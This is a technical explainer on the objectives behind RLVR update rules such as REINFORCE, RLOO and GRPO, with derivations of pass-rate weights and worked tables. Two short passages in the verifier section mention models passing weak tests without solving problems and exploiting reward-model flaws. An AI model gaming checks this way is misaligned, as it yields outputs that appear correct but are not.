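# Policy-gradient objectives for training language models with verifiable rewards

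## Checkable rewards, pass rates and the policy gradient

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts each problem several times, a program marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training algorithm changes the model's parameters to make the right attempts more probable. The model doesn't need human-written solutions to copy. Developers use RLVR after pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. By late 2025 it had become the dominant way to improve language models' reasoning, according to *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025).

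A well-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the company DeepSeek presented in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek gave the model no human demonstrations at this stage, only a reward for correct final answers and another for using the required format. During training, its average accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Developers train language models on verifiable rewards with several update rules, including REINFORCE, RLOO, GRPO and MaxRL, which their inventors justify in different ways. When rewards are right-or-wrong, most of these rules move the model, on average, in the direction that raises its chance of solving any given problem. They differ mainly in how much weight they give each problem. Deriving this shared result takes a handful of definitions and about a page of calculus.

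### One training step

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, boil the whole family down to a loop: sample prompts, generate responses, label them good or bad, fine-tune on the result. A *prompt* x is a problem that the trainer gives to the model. A *response* y is one complete answer that the model samples, including any reasoning it writes on the way (many papers call it a rollout). Spelled out a little further, one step goes like this:

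1. Draw a batch of prompts from the training set.
2. Sample N responses to each prompt from the current model. The N responses to one prompt form a *group*.
3. Run the *verifier*, the program that checks answers, on every response. A correct response gets the reward r = 1 and a wrong one gets r = 0. Write c for the number of correct responses in the group.
4. Turn the rewards in each group into one number per response, its *advantage*.
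5. For each response, find the direction in parameter space that would make it more probable, and multiply that direction by the advantage. Average over all responses and move the parameters a small distance that way.

A positive advantage makes a response more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. Otherwise, as Davis and Recht point out, the last step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, but on examples the model wrote itself. Update rules differ mostly in step 4.

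Batch sizes vary a lot. DeepSeek used 32 prompts per step with 16 responses each. The larger experiments in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used 256 prompts with 16 responses each, while those in *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) used 16 prompts with 8 responses each. N, the number of responses per prompt, is usually small, so a group gives only a rough estimate of how hard its prompt is.

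Training is *on-policy* when every update uses only responses from the current version of the model, which is called the "policy" in reinforcement learning. Large systems often depart from this slightly. DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at a time and split them into 16 updates of 512, so every update after the first used responses from an earlier version of the model.

### What a program can check

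Mathematics problems with a definite final answer are the easiest to check. DeepSeek had the model put its answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a simple rule could compare it with the reference answer. For programming problems, a compiler runs the response against a set of test cases. Proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle check every step of a formal proof mechanically. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists factual questions whose answers can be looked up in a database, and games that end in a win or a loss. Researchers have extended the method to agents, which are models that call tools and act over many turns, using the outcome of the task as the reward. *MInTRL* (2026) lists several such systems.

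"Correct" here always means "accepted by the verifier", so the details of the verifier matter. In *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?*, the checker looked for the answer only in the last 300 characters of a response, and a response that hit the length limit could still earn its reward if the answer was there. Weak tests are a bigger worry, since a program can pass them without solving the problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* treats this as the only way the method can fail, because there is no learned judge to fool. That may be right, but this failure can take many forms. Everything below concerns the probability of passing the check, and changing the objective cannot fix a check that accepts wrong answers.

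Many tasks have no such program. DeepSeek gives writing as an example, and *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) covers settings where a reference answer is missing or insufficient. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts general instructions and long-form proofs as non-verifiable, though a program could check the same proof if it were written in Lean.

The usual substitute for a verifier is a reward model, which learns to predict which responses people prefer. DeepSeek used reward models for general prompts, but used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training against them risked teaching the model to exploit their flaws. Training on checkable problems does little to improve responses to other prompts. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), a small Llama model scored 26.0 on Arena-Hard,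 a benchmark of open-ended chat, before training. It scored between 25.0 and 27.2 after training with a verifier, and 45.9 after training with a reward model on chat prompts.

### Pass rates and scores

The *pass rate* p of a prompt is the probability that one response from the current model is correct. It depends on both the prompt and the model, so it changes during training. Since p can't be observed directly, a training step estimates it with the *measured pass rate* c/N, where c is the number of correct responses among the N sampled for the prompt.

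Users who can check answers often sample several and keep any that works. The matching quantity is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k independent responses is correct. All k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A prompt with p = 0.1 has a pass@16 of about 0.81.

The *score* of a response is the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the model's parameters. (The term comes from statistics and doesn't mean a grade.) A gradient is a list of partial derivatives, one per parameter, and it points in the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. The score is therefore the "direction that would make it more probable" in step 5. A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time, so the probability of a response is a product of token probabilities. The logarithm of that product is a sum, so the response's score is the sum of the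 token scores. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* works through this and shows that it takes only a few lines of code.

### The log-derivative identity

Write π(y) for the probability that the model gives response y to a fixed prompt, and s(y) = ∇ log π(y) for the score. The pass rate is the total probability of the correct responses:

p = Σ r(y) π(y),

where the sum runs over every possible response. Whether an answer is right does not depend on the model's parameters, so the gradient falls only on π:

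∇p = Σ r(y) ∇π(y).

There are far too many responses to add up, and sampling does not help yet, because an average over samples weights each response by its probability and this sum does not. The fix is the log-derivative identity. By the chain rule, ∇ log π(y) = ∇π(y) / π(y), which rearranges to

∇π(y) = π(y) s(y).

Put that into the sum and the missing probability appears:

∇p = Σ π(y) r(y) s(y) = E[r s],

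where E is the average over responses that the model samples. This is the *policy gradient* for a single prompt. To estimate it, sample N responses, multiply each score by its reward and take the mean. The verifier never has to be differentiable. It only has to return 0 or 1. With the reward itself as the advantage, this is REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992.

### Subtracting a baseline

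The estimate is right on average but noisy, and it throws away the wrong responses altogether. The remedy rests on a small fact about scores. The probabilities of all responses add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero:

0 = Σ ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) s(y) = E[s].

Scores average to zero over the model's own responses. Take any number b that does not depend on the response in question, and

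E[(r − b) s] = E[r s] − b E[s] = ∇p.

So the algorithm can subtract a *baseline* b from every reward and leave the expected update exactly as it was.

Subtracting a baseline b from the reward r reduces the noise in the gradient estimate, but how much depends on the prompt's pass rate p. Suppose correct and wrong responses have scores of about the same length. Then the mean squared size of one response's contribution is proportional to the mean of (r − b)². This mean is p without a baseline and p(1 − p) with b = p, the best choice under this assumption. The baseline reduces it tenfold for a prompt with p = 0.9, from 0.9 to 0.09, but by only 1% for a prompt with p = 0.01, from 0.01 to 0.0099.

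Since p is unknown, practical algorithms estimate the baseline from the group. RLOO uses the mean reward of the other N − 1 responses, which keeps the expected update exact. Using the plain group mean c/N slightly breaks the condition, because each response's own reward enters its baseline. This does very little harm, since the resulting advantages are the RLOO advantages times (N − 1)/N, as Lambert shows. With N = 16, the expected update keeps its direction and is one sixteenth shorter. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes the relative weight of prompts.

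If all the responses in a group are correct, or all are wrong, every reward equals the baseline and every advantage is zero. Such a *zero-variance group* takes as much compute to generate as any other but contributes nothing to the update.

### The gradient of the pass rate

Combining the two facts gives an identity on which the comparison of objectives depends. Let S₁ be the mean score of correct responses to a prompt and S₀ the mean score of wrong ones, with p strictly between 0 and 1. In E[r s] only the correct responses count, and they make up a fraction p of the total, so

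∇p = p S₁, and therefore S₁ = ∇p / p.

Scores average to zero overall, so p S₁ + (1 − p) S₀ = 0, and therefore

S₀ = −∇p / (1 − p).

Subtract the second from the first:

S₁ − S₀ = ∇p / p + ∇p / (1 − p) = ∇p / (p(1 − p)).

Rearranged, this is

**∇p = p(1 − p) (S₁ − S₀).**

Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, prove as a lemma that the gradient of the pass rate p is p(1 − p)(S₁ − S₀), where S₁ and S₀ are the average gradients of log-probability over correct and wrong responses. They use this identity to interpret a range of update rules. The difference S₁ − S₀ points towards what correct responses have in common and away from what wrong ones have in common. The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the reward, which peaks at 0.25 when p is one half and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

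We can check the identity with a toy model that has one parameter θ and two possible responses, one right and one wrong. The right response has probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Its score is 1 − p, and the score of the wrong response is −p. The difference is 1, so the identity gives ∇p = p(1 − p), which matches the derivative of the logistic function.

The same structure appears in a real batch. If c of a prompt's N responses are correct and the baseline is the group mean, the update for that prompt is exactly (c/N)(1 − c/N) times the difference between the average score of the correct responses and the average score of the wrong ones. Many other rules multiply the same difference by another function of the pass rate, which makes them comparable.

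In a real model, unlike the toy example, S₁ − S₀ is a vector with many components, and its norm varies from prompt to prompt, so two prompts with the same pass rate, and therefore the same p(1 − p), can have gradients of very different sizes.

### Clipping and the drift penalty

Practical algorithms usually add one or both of two restraints. The first, *clipping*, comes from an older algorithm called PPO and is meant for training that makes several updates from one batch of responses. For each token (or, in some versions, each whole response), the algorithm divides its probability under the current model by its probability under the version that sampled it. If the advantage is positive, the algorithm stops raising the probability once this ratio exceeds a limit, typically 1.2, and if the advantage is negative, it stops lowering the probability once the ratio falls below a limit, typically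 0.8. At the first update on a fresh batch, the ratio is exactly 1, so clipping has no effect and the derivation above still holds.

As the policy moves further from the one that sampled the responses, a fixed limit on the ratio affects some responses more than others. With the group mean as baseline, a lone correct response among N has an advantage of (N − 1)/N, while each of N − 1 correct responses has an advantage of 1/N. The larger advantage pushes up the probability of a rare correct response more strongly, so its ratio reaches the limit sooner. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that fixed limits suppress such responses disproportionately. Some developers raise the upper limit. *GRAIL* (2026) sets it at 1.28, and DeepSeek set it at 11 in the first stage of training DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, after finding that low limits cut off the gradient for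 many tokens.

The *drift penalty* is a multiple of the KL divergence, subtracted from the objective. The KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution over responses has moved from that of a reference model, usually the starting model. A larger multiple keeps the model closer to the reference but lowers the reward it achieves. DeepSeek used a multiple of 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, which lets the model eventually move far from where it started. *GRAIL* sets the penalty to zero, and Lambert notes that many reasoning projects now omit it.

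*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) tested whether the clipping limit and the drift penalty explain why a model fails to learn from its rare successes on some problems. Neither raising the limit nor removing the penalty made those problems learnable.

### Five example prompts

Five prompts, from nearly hopeless to nearly certain, make the differences between objectives concrete. The middle columns assume a group of 16.

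| Pass rate p | Expected number correct | pass@16 | p(1 − p) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.149 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.815 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 8 | just under 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 14.4 | just under 1 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 15.84 | just under 1 | 0.0099 |

The last column is symmetric around p = 0.5. An algorithm that maximizes the plain average pass rate multiplies S₁ − S₀ by 0.0099 both for the prompt the model almost never solves and for the one it almost always solves. That is about a twenty-fifth of the factor at p = 0.5. The pass rate can still rise by 99 percentage points on the first of these prompts, but by only one on the second. Much of the difference between the rival objectives is in whether they give two such prompts equal weight.

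A more basic problem with the prompt at 0.01 is that 85% of its groups contain no correct response. Davis and Recht stress that if neither the model nor the engineer can produce correct answers, no version of the policy gradient will make progress. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how much success training needs in one small setting. They trained tiny language models on puzzles in which a familiar tool sometimes stops working and the player has to switch to another. When the starting model rarely switched, the trained model nearly always learned to switch everywhere or nowhere.

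The expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won predicted whether a run learned to switch. About 10 such groups gave a run a one-in-ten chance of learning, about 35 gave even odds and about 80 gave nine in ten. For the same number of attempts, many small groups worked better than a few large ones, because a second success in a group adds little. Nine in ten runs learned to switch when the researchers divided 102,400 attempts into groups of 4, compared with one in ten when they used groups of 256.

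The figure of 35 is specific to those models and that recipe, and it changed with the learning rate, optimizer and model size. The number of groups needed to get 35 with at least one success can be calculated, though. With 16 responses per prompt, it is about 236 at p = 0.01 and 43 at p = 0.1.

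## How to find the objective behind an update rule

A prompt's advantages determine how much it counts in the update. Researchers choose advantages for reasons such as reducing noise, evening out step sizes or pushing harder on difficult problems, but the choice also determines what the training maximizes. A short calculation recovers this objective from the advantages, and the reverse calculation derives advantages from a chosen objective.

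All these rules do gradient ascent on the average over prompts of F(p), where p is the prompt's pass rate and F is a function, nearly always increasing, called the *transform*. By the chain rule, the gradient of F(p) is F′(p) ∇p, and the factor F′(p) is called the *pass-rate weight*, w(p). For the plain average pass rate, F(p) = p and w(p) = 1. Davis and Recht arrived at this view in October 2025, and Thrampoulidis and colleagues did so independently the same month.

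### From the advantages to the objective

Assume that the group is large, so that the measured pass rate c/N equals p. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write the advantage of a correct response, A₁(p), and the advantage of a wrong response, A₀(p), as functions of p.
2. Collect the factors on the two mean scores. A fraction p of the responses are correct, with mean score S₁, and the rest are wrong, with mean score S₀. The expected update is therefore a(p) S₁ − b(p) S₀, where a(p) = p A₁(p) and b(p) = −(1 − p) A₀(p).
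3. Combine the factors into the pass-rate weight: **w(p) = a(p)/p + b(p)/(1 − p)**.
4. Integrate w(p) to get F(p).

The proof takes one line, because the previous section already found that S₁ = ∇p/p and S₀ = −∇p/(1 − p). Putting these into the update from step 2 gives

a(p) S₁ − b(p) S₀ = [a(p)/p + b(p)/(1 − p)] ∇p = w(p) ∇p,

which is the gradient of any F whose derivative is w. Thrampoulidis and colleagues state this result as their Claim 3.

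A shortcut is to substitute the definitions of a and b into step 3, which gives w(p) = A₁(p) − A₀(p), so the weight is the gap between the two advantages. Adding the same amount to both advantages, as a baseline does, changes neither the gap nor the objective. Doubling every advantage doubles F, which has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. Davis and Recht base their proof on this gap. They hold fixed the number of other correct responses in the group, which makes their version exact for groups of any size but makes F more complicated.

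REINFORCE and RLOO are good test cases for this method. REINFORCE gives correct responses an advantage of 1 and incorrect ones 0, so a = p and b = 0. In a large group, RLOO gives them advantages of 1 − p and −p, so a and b both equal p(1 − p). The gap between the two advantages is 1 for both rules, so both maximize the average pass rate and differ only in noise.

The calculation should also include anything else that changes how much a prompt counts. The developers of the language model Kimi 1.5 sampled prompts with probability proportional to 1 − c/N, so that hard ones came up more often. Thrampoulidis and colleagues point out that this has the same effect as multiplying the advantages by 1 − c/N. If a trainer combined this sampling with RLOO, the weight would be 1 − p and F would be p − p²/2. This is half of pass@2, so the trainer would be maximizing the probability of at least one success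 in two attempts without changing the reward.

### An example: dividing by the variance

Suppose a trainer divides each advantage by the variance of the group's rewards, p(1 − p), instead of by the standard deviation as GRPO does. The advantages become

A₁ = (1 − p) / (p(1 − p)) = 1/p and A₀ = −p / (p(1 − p)) = −1/(1 − p).

Multiplying by the fractions of correct and wrong responses gives a = 1 and b = 1. Step 3 then gives

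w(p) = 1/p + 1/(1 − p) = 1/(p(1 − p)),

and its integral is F(p) = ln p − ln(1 − p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). This is the log-odds of a correct answer, as Davis and Recht note.

Equal gains in the average pass rate can correspond to very different gains in log-odds. Raising one prompt's pass rate from 0.01 to 0.10, another's from 0.50 to 0.59 and another's from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 0.09 each time, but the gains in log-odds are 2.40, 0.36 and 2.40. The log-odds also has no upper limit, so improving a nearly solved prompt can still add a lot to the objective. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 adds another 2.31. Someone who only wanted to normalize the rewards might not have intended to optimize this objective.

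### From the objective to the advantages

To go the other way, choose F, differentiate it and give each response the advantage

**A = F′(c/N) (r − c/N).**

When c/N = p, a correct response gets F′(p)(1 − p) and a wrong one gets −F′(p) p. The difference is F′(p), as required. Thrampoulidis and colleagues give this method and describe it as a one-line change to existing GRPO code.

For example, the transform F(p) = 2√p gives hard prompts extra weight. Its derivative is 1/√p. In a group of 16 with one correct response, c/N is 1/16 and F′ is 4, so the correct response gets an advantage of 3.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. Without the transform, these would be 0.94 and −0.06. With nine correct responses, F′ is 4/3, and the advantages are 0.58 and −0.75 instead of 0.44 and −0.56. With none correct, the formula multiplies infinity by zero, so the code needs a separate rule for that case. The natural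 choice is an advantage of zero, which is the limit of a wrong response's advantage as c/N approaches zero.

This transform belongs to a family that Thrampoulidis and colleagues suggest, F(p) = p^q/q for any positive q. Setting q = 1 gives the pass rate. Values below 1 give more weight to hard prompts, and values above 1 give more to easy ones. With q = 2, F is half the probability that two independent responses are both correct, which could suit an application that needs consistently correct answers more than occasional correct ones.

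The recipe uses c/N in place of p, so the actual weight differs from F′(p) when groups are small. Davis and Recht give another construction that is exact whenever F is a polynomial of degree at most N.

### Two meanings of "weight"

Two published descriptions of GRPO seem to contradict each other, but both are correct because the weights they describe apply to different quantities. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) says that GRPO's weight "blows up on both very hard and already-easy prompts". *MCPO* (Liao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) finds that the weight peaks at a pass rate of one half and shrinks to zero at the extremes.

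*SoftmaxGRPO* gives the pass-rate weight w(p), which multiplies ∇p, while Liao and colleagues give the factor that multiplies S₁ − S₀, the difference between the mean scores. Since ∇p = p(1 − p)(S₁ − S₀), the second factor equals w(p) p(1 − p), usually called the *effective gradient weight*. For GRPO in large groups, w(p) is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is smallest at p = 1/2, and the effective gradient weight is √(p(1 − p)), which is largest there.

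The one-parameter model from the previous section illustrates the distinction. In that model, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and S₁ − S₀ is exactly 1, so the expected step in θ is w(p) p(1 − p). The table gives both quantities for the five example prompts.

| Pass rate p | No division: w | No division: step | Divide by standard deviation: w | Divide by standard deviation: step | Divide by variance: w | Divide by variance: step |
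| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.0099 | 10.1 | 0.0995 | 101 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.09 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 11.1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.09 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 11.1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.0099 | 10.1 | 0.0995 | 101 | 1 |

Dividing by the standard deviation shifts weight towards extreme values of p. The step at p = 0.5 is 25 times the step at p = 0.01 without the division, and only five times with it. The largest step is still at p = 0.5, however, and only dividing by the variance makes the steps equal.

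A large advantage for one response is easy to confuse with a large weight for the whole prompt. *What Broke & Why* (2026) uses a group of eight with a 7–1 split to argue that GRPO gives nearly decided prompts larger advantages than evenly split ones. That holds for the one wrong response, whose advantage is −2.65, compared with ±1 in an even split. The seven correct responses get only 0.38 each. The prompt as a whole gets less weight than an evenly split one. Its update is 0.33 times the difference between the mean scores of its correct and wrong responses, and the factor for an even split is 0.5.

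Papers use the same or similar terms for different weightings. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) uses "difficulty bias" for the effect of dividing by the standard deviation, and proposes dropping the division. *DisCO* (2025) uses almost the same phrase for the factor p(1 − p), which remains after the division is dropped. *SoftmaxGRPO* applies "uniform" to REINFORCE, where w(p) = 1. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, apply it to division by the variance, where the effective gradient weight is 1. A reported weight may multiply either ∇p or S₁ − S₀, so comparing weights across papers requires knowing which one each paper uses.

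The pass-rate weight gives the value of one more percentage point of pass rate on one prompt compared with a point on another. The effective gradient weight is closer to the size of a prompt's contribution to the update, but that size also depends on the length of S₁ − S₀. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) notes the same limit in its own argument for prompts near 50%, which concerns the strength of the reward signal and not the whole gradient.

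The share of gradient weight that goes to easy, medium, and hard prompts also depends on the mix of prompts. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, added up effective gradient weights over Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured pass rates for a Llama model. In the limit of large groups, prompts with pass rates below 0.1 or above 0.9 received 13.9% of the total without division by the standard deviation and 24.7% with it. Prompts with pass rates between 0.4 and 0.6 received 22.8% without division and 17.5% with it. So under GRPO, the extremes get more total weight than the middle on this dataset because they contain so many prompts, although each extreme prompt gets less.

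In the one-parameter model, a small change in θ changes the pass rate p by p(1 − p) times as much, so p rises at a rate of w(p) p²(1 − p)², which differs from both weights. Heckel and colleagues analyse a different idealization, in which training adjusts the probabilities of responses directly and a KL penalty limits each change. There the pass rate rises at a rate proportional to w(p) p(1 − p), which has the same form as the step in θ in the one-parameter model.

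### Why the best policy is the same and the training is not

Any increasing F is largest at p = 1, so a model flexible enough to solve every prompt with certainty would maximize the average of F(p) by doing so. Davis and Recht compare choosing F to choosing between hinge loss and logistic loss, two standard ways of training a classifier, which lead to the same boundary when the classes are perfectly separable. They see no reason to prefer any transform to the plain pass rate, and expect the best choice to vary with the task.

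This argument applies less cleanly to the log-odds, which is infinite at p = 1. The average can therefore grow without limit while the model perfects a single prompt and does not improve on the others. Progress toward solving every prompt still raises the average, but a high average no longer means that the model is close to solving them all.

Some published objectives do not always increase with the pass rate p. To illustrate their recipe, Thrampoulidis and colleagues add to GRPO's transform a multiple λ of the entropy of the right-or-wrong outcome, which is highest at p = 0.5. The sum is largest at p = 1 when λ is below about 1.5. At λ = 2 it is largest at p ≈ 0.76, so the objective favors a model that fails nearly a quarter of its attempts over one that always succeeds. They suggest that the entropy term might guard against overfitting. Anyone who adds such a term by adjusting advantages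 should first work out the resulting objective F.

With a single prompt, every update points along ∇p and w(p) changes only its length, so with small steps all the rules follow the same path to the optimum at different speeds. Differences in what the model learns come from training on many prompts that share parameters, for a limited number of steps.

A limit on training steps matters because the rules raise p at very different speeds. In the one-parameter model with very large groups, the learning rates can be set so that θ moves at one unit per unit of time at p = 0.5 under every rule. Raising p from 0.01 to 0.5 then takes 27 units of time without division, 10 with division by the standard deviation and 4.6 with division by the variance. If training stops after 12 units, p has passed 0.5 under both rules that use division, but the prompt is still hard without it.

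Bay and Yearick ran a version of this with 6,000 simulated prompts, each with its own parameter and a starting pass rate drawn from Big-Math. After 150 steps with groups of eight, the hardest quarter of prompts had reached a mean pass rate of 0.99 with division by the standard deviation and 0.88 without it. Some of that gap may be due to faster training, since at a fixed learning rate the division makes every step at least twice as large. Prompts also couldn't compete with each other in this simulation, because they shared no parameters.

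Shared parameters can also change where training converges. Suppose that 60% of the prompts need one method and 40% need another, and that the model cannot tell them apart. If it uses the majority's method with probability t, the pass rates are t and 1 − t. The average pass rate is highest at t = 1, where the model solves all of the 60% and none of the rest. Maximizing the average of F(p) = 2√p instead gives a t of about 0.69. The average pass rate falls from 0.60 to 0.54, but the minority's pass rate rises from zero to 0.31. Dividing by the standard deviation or the variance would still push t toward 1, because those weights are the same for pass rates of t and 1 − t, which leaves the majority with the larger gradient at every t.

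In real training runs, the choice of update rule sometimes affects the pass rate a model reaches. Heckel and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles, starting from a pass rate of about 0.025. RLOO, GRPO and division by the variance all levelled off near 0.74, while rules that gave hard prompts more weight reached about 0.80. On the MATH benchmark, a Llama model started at 0.38 and finished between 0.53 and 0.56 with every rule they tried.

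The puzzle result tests more than F, because the better rules also lowered the probability of every response in groups with no correct responses. One of these rules did worse without this feature but still beat GRPO, so the weighting seems to explain part of the gain.

### Where the calculation stops being exact

The correspondence between advantages and objectives depends on rewards being 0 or 1. The variance of such a reward depends only on its mean, so GRPO's divisor is a function of p. With partial credit, prompts with the same mean reward can have different variances. For example, suppose one prompt's responses earn 0 or 1 and another's earn 0.4 or 0.6, with equal probability in each case. Both prompts have a mean reward of 0.5, but their standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.1, so GRPO gives them weights of 2 and 10. No function of the mean reward can produce both weights. Plain REINFORCE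 still performs gradient ascent on the mean reward. Trainers can also apply the other weightings to graded rewards, as Heckel and colleagues suggest, but those weightings no longer correspond to a transform F of the mean reward.

The calculation also requires that each response gets one final reward and that all its tokens share the same advantage. It doesn't cover rules that treat tokens differently. The original GRPO is a mild case, because it divides each response's contribution by its length, which, according to *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, biases training towards longer responses. The averages in step 2 then become averages of scores divided by length, so S₁ = ∇p/p no longer applies. Unless all responses are equally long, the update is no longer a multiple of ∇p. The GRPO formulas in this literature, including those above, leave out the length division.

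Finally, the result holds only when training is on-policy and clipping is inactive, so it covers only the first update on each batch. Thrampoulidis and colleagues still recommend using the advantages from their recipe in systems that make more updates, and inserting them before the clipping step. In those systems, F describes the training only roughly, without a guarantee.

### Which correct answer?

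Even where the calculation is exact, an objective of the form F(p) doesn't determine how the model divides probability among acceptable responses. Most problems have many of these, such as different proofs of a theorem or different programs that pass the tests. Since p is their total probability, F(p) is the same whether the model spreads that probability over a thousand solutions or puts it all on one. Dymetman (2026) makes this point about the plain expected reward in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, and it holds for every F because F depends on the responses only through p.

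Gradient ascent favors correct responses that are already likely, even though the objective depends only on p, the total probability of a correct response. Suppose a model has a separate adjustable parameter for each response, and the responses' probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of those parameters. The gradient of p with respect to a correct response's parameter is that response's probability times 1 − p. If two correct responses have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 and the rest are wrong, the gradients are 0.14 and 0.07, so the first response becomes even more likely relative to the second. Using F(p) as the objective multiplies both gradients by the same w(p), so no choice of F prevents this.

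In principle, a drift penalty can preserve the starting model's proportions among correct responses. Dymetman shows that adding a KL penalty of size β to the plain reward gives the objective a unique best distribution. This distribution is the starting model with the probability of each correct response multiplied by e^(1/β) and all probabilities then rescaled to sum to 1. As β shrinks toward 0, the probability of wrong responses also approaches 0, which leaves what he calls the *filtered model*, the starting model restricted to its correct responses. In his toy example, the starting model gives three correct responses probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and the filtered model gives them 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36.

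A real model may be unable to represent that distribution, in which case the penalty gives weaker protection. Dymetman compares two imperfect candidates in the same example. One is correct 93% of the time and keeps the starting model's proportions among the correct responses. The other is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single response. The concentrated candidate scores higher on the objective whenever β is below about 0.064. Reducing the penalty to gain accuracy can therefore select for a narrow model, though an example with only five responses gives little indication of the values of β at which this would happen in practice.

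Dymetman offers this as an explanation for a common complaint about RLVR, that trained models sometimes solve fewer problems than the starting model when both get many attempts. The link has to be indirect, because pass@k on any one prompt depends only on p, so settling on a single correct solution to that prompt doesn't lower it. It can lower pass@k only on other prompts, such as those where only an abandoned approach worked.

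## Weighting prompts equally or dividing by the standard deviation

RLOO and GRPO are common starting points for training with verifiable rewards, and papers that propose other methods often use them as baselines. Both compare each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. RLOO uses this difference directly, which gives every prompt the same weight, whatever its pass rate. GRPO also divides the difference by the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt, so the weight varies with the pass rate.

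Both rules simplify PPO, long the standard algorithm for training language models on human preferences. PPO takes its baseline from a *critic*, a second network that learns to predict the reward. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) points out that PPO can need four models in memory at once: the model in training, a reference model, a reward model and the critic. It recommends replacing PPO with RLOO, which Kool, van Hoof and Welling devised in 2019. *DeepSeekMath*, published the same month as *Back to Basics*, introduced GRPO, which replaces the critic with the group's average reward. Training with GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's scores by 4 to 6 percentage points on each of four English and Chinese benchmarks.

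### Equal weights and the leave-one-out baseline

REINFORCE, RLOO and Dr. GRPO all have w(p) = 1 and maximize the average pass rate. They differ in the baseline they subtract from the reward.

The simplest REINFORCE subtracts nothing. A common refinement subtracts the running average of all rewards so far in training, which is the same number for every prompt. With RLOO's leave-one-out baseline, the advantage of a response is

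A = r − (number of correct responses among the other N − 1) / (N − 1).

Suppose 4 of 16 responses are correct. For a correct response, 3 of the other 15 are correct, so its advantage is 1 − 3/15 = 0.8. For a wrong response, 4 of the other 15 are correct, so its advantage is −4/15, or about −0.27.

Subtracting the leave-one-out mean lowers the variance because a reward depends on both the prompt's difficulty and the response's quality, and only the quality helps decide which responses to reinforce. The leave-one-out mean estimates the difficulty of each prompt, so subtracting it removes that part of the reward. Subtracting a running average removes only the difficulty of a typical prompt. The table compares the two baselines by the mean of (r − b)², where r is the reward and b is the baseline. As before, this is proportional to the noise if all scores have about the same length. The running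 average is 0.5, and each group has 16 responses.

| Pass rate p | No baseline | Running average | Leave-one-out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.0106 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.096 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.267 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.096 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.0106 |

The leave-one-out figures are N/(N − 1) times p(1 − p), the value for a baseline of exactly p. They are 7% higher than that value for a group of 16 and twice as high for a group of two. When p is below 1/N, having no baseline is slightly better than leave-one-out. The running average does badly on hard prompts. At p = 0.01, it makes the update 25 times as noisy as having no baseline would, because nearly every response is wrong and gets an advantage of −0.5, and the contributions of these responses to the update cancel on average but not within one small group.

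Ahmadian and colleagues tested these rules on preference data with Llama and Pythia models. A basic policy gradient beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, and RLOO beat PPO and two methods that avoid reinforcement learning. They argue that variance matters less for language models than in earlier research on robots and games, since a pre-trained model already concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step. When they adjusted PPO to reduce variance by accepting more bias, the reward fell steadily. They used reward models, which can score every response differently. Right-or-wrong rewards carry less information, particularly on hard prompts where a whole group often fails, so variance may matter more with such rewards.

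*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* introduces Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". It removes two divisions from GRPO, one by the standard deviation of the rewards and one by the length of each response. The result is RLOO with a slightly smaller learning rate.

### What the division does

In a large group, GRPO's advantages are √((1 − p)/p) for a correct response and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a wrong one. The gap between them is the pass-rate weight:

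w(p) = √((1 − p)/p) + √(p/(1 − p)) = 1/√(p(1 − p)).

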